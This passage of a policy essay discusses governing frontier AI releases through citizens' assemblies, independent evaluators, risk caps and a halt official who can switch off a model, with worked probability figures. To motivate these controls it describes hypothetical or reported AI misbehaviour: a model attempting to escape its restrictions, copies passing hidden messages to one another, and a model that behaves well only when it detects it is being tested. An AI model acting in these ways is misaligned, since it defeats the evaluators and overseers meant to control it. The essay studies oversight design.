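Ovadya and colleagues don't think a higher level is always better. An assembly that is unrepresentative, poorly informed or open to manipulation could bind a company to a bad decision. They therefore judge the quality of the process separately from the level, along with the company's ability to commit and the public's willingness to trust the outcome. A company can also use different levels for different decisions, or accept a binding decision for only two years. For catastrophic risk, level 4 seems the most useful. A company could call an assembly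 when it started training a model, and the members would have months to deliberate before the model was ready, while Ireland's assembly needed only two weekends for climate change.

Google's experience shows how fragile such promises are. In an interview that Masley quotes, Suleyman describes two years of work on a nine-member outside ethics board. The board had no legal power to block anything and saw only what the company chose to show it. When Google announced the members, people objected to one of them, the president of a conservative think tank, over past remarks about gay and transgender people. Within a week several members had left and the board had collapsed. Google's parent company then dropped a plan to turn DeepMind into a separate company with a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affected.

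Any group that resembles the world's population will include many people whose opinions Google's staff find offensive. A company that can't tolerate one such person on an advisory board is unlikely to obey an assembly with many of them. So a company's commitment to obey an assembly has to be hard to withdraw, for example through a contract that an outside body can enforce in court. But even a fully binding commitment would apply to only one company. If OpenAI's assembly chose strict limits, OpenAI might lose the market to a rival that has no assembly.

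### One release, step by step

Suppose a company plans a model that can run a software business for weeks without help. A law could divide the decisions about its release as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk is acceptable | Congress, after hearing experts and a citizens' assembly | Before training begins |
| Whether the model meets the limit | Independent evaluators whom the government assigns | Before internal use and again before release |
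| Whether to stop it | A named official | Within minutes of a serious alert |
| Whether the official was right to stop it | Congress | Within 30 days |

Congress might cap the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 over ten years for all new frontier models combined. If the regulator expected 100 releases in that time, it could allow each one a risk of about 1 in 100,000. If the catastrophe were human extinction, the total cap would mean eight million expected deaths. Legislators who thought that was too high could choose a lower cap, but they would have to do so in public and defend it at the next election.

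The evaluators can't directly observe a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe, but they can measure events that might lead to one, such as attempts by the model to escape its restrictions. If it makes no attempt in 30,000 independent test tasks, they can be 95% confident that it does so in fewer than 1 task in 10,000, because a model with that rate would get through all the tests only about 5% of the time (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But if customers gave the model a million tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 attempts every day. If monitoring stopped 99.9% of them, one would still succeed every ten days on average.

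Experts would then have to judge how likely a successful escape is to grow into a catastrophe. Two teams of evaluators could estimate this likelihood separately and publish their reasoning. The regulator would use the higher estimate and refuse the release if it exceeded the limit, because Congress has put the burden of proof on the developer.

Now suppose the regulator approves the model, and three weeks later monitors find copies of it passing hidden messages to one another. The official orders a halt and doesn't have to prove that the model is over the limit. A bill described in Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power. In this example, the halt lasts 30 days, and the official must send Congress written reasons within three days. Meanwhile the evaluators repeat their tests with the new evidence.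 If the model passes, service resumes unless Congress votes to extend the halt. If it fails, it stays off until the company has fixed it, even if Congress does nothing.

The official is probably the weakest point. A president who wants faster AI could appoint someone who never orders a halt, or dismiss someone who does. Giving a second official, perhaps in California, the same power would help. If each of them misses a real danger 20% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently, both will miss it only 4% of the time. There would also be more false alarms. If each wrongly halts a safe model 10% of the time, at least one of them will do so 19% of the time. The extra false alarms seem worth accepting because a pause lasts only 30 days.

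The evaluators could also be wrong for reasons that more testing won't fix. GPT-6 Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, and a model that behaves well only during tests could pass all 30,000 of them. The limit, however precise, would then be meaningless in practice. Surprise tests in realistic settings and monitoring after release would reduce the problem, but if evaluators had good evidence that a model was hiding its behaviour, they couldn't honestly certify it at any level of risk.

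A halt works only if someone can still switch the model off. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026, so the law would have to require regular drills. Drills don't help once a company has published a model for anyone to download or a thief has copied it, so the decision to publish needs a stricter limit than the decision to sell access. An American law also covers only companies within American reach. If DeepSeek released a model that used up the whole ten-year allowance, the world would exceed that allowance even if Congress kept every American company within its limit.
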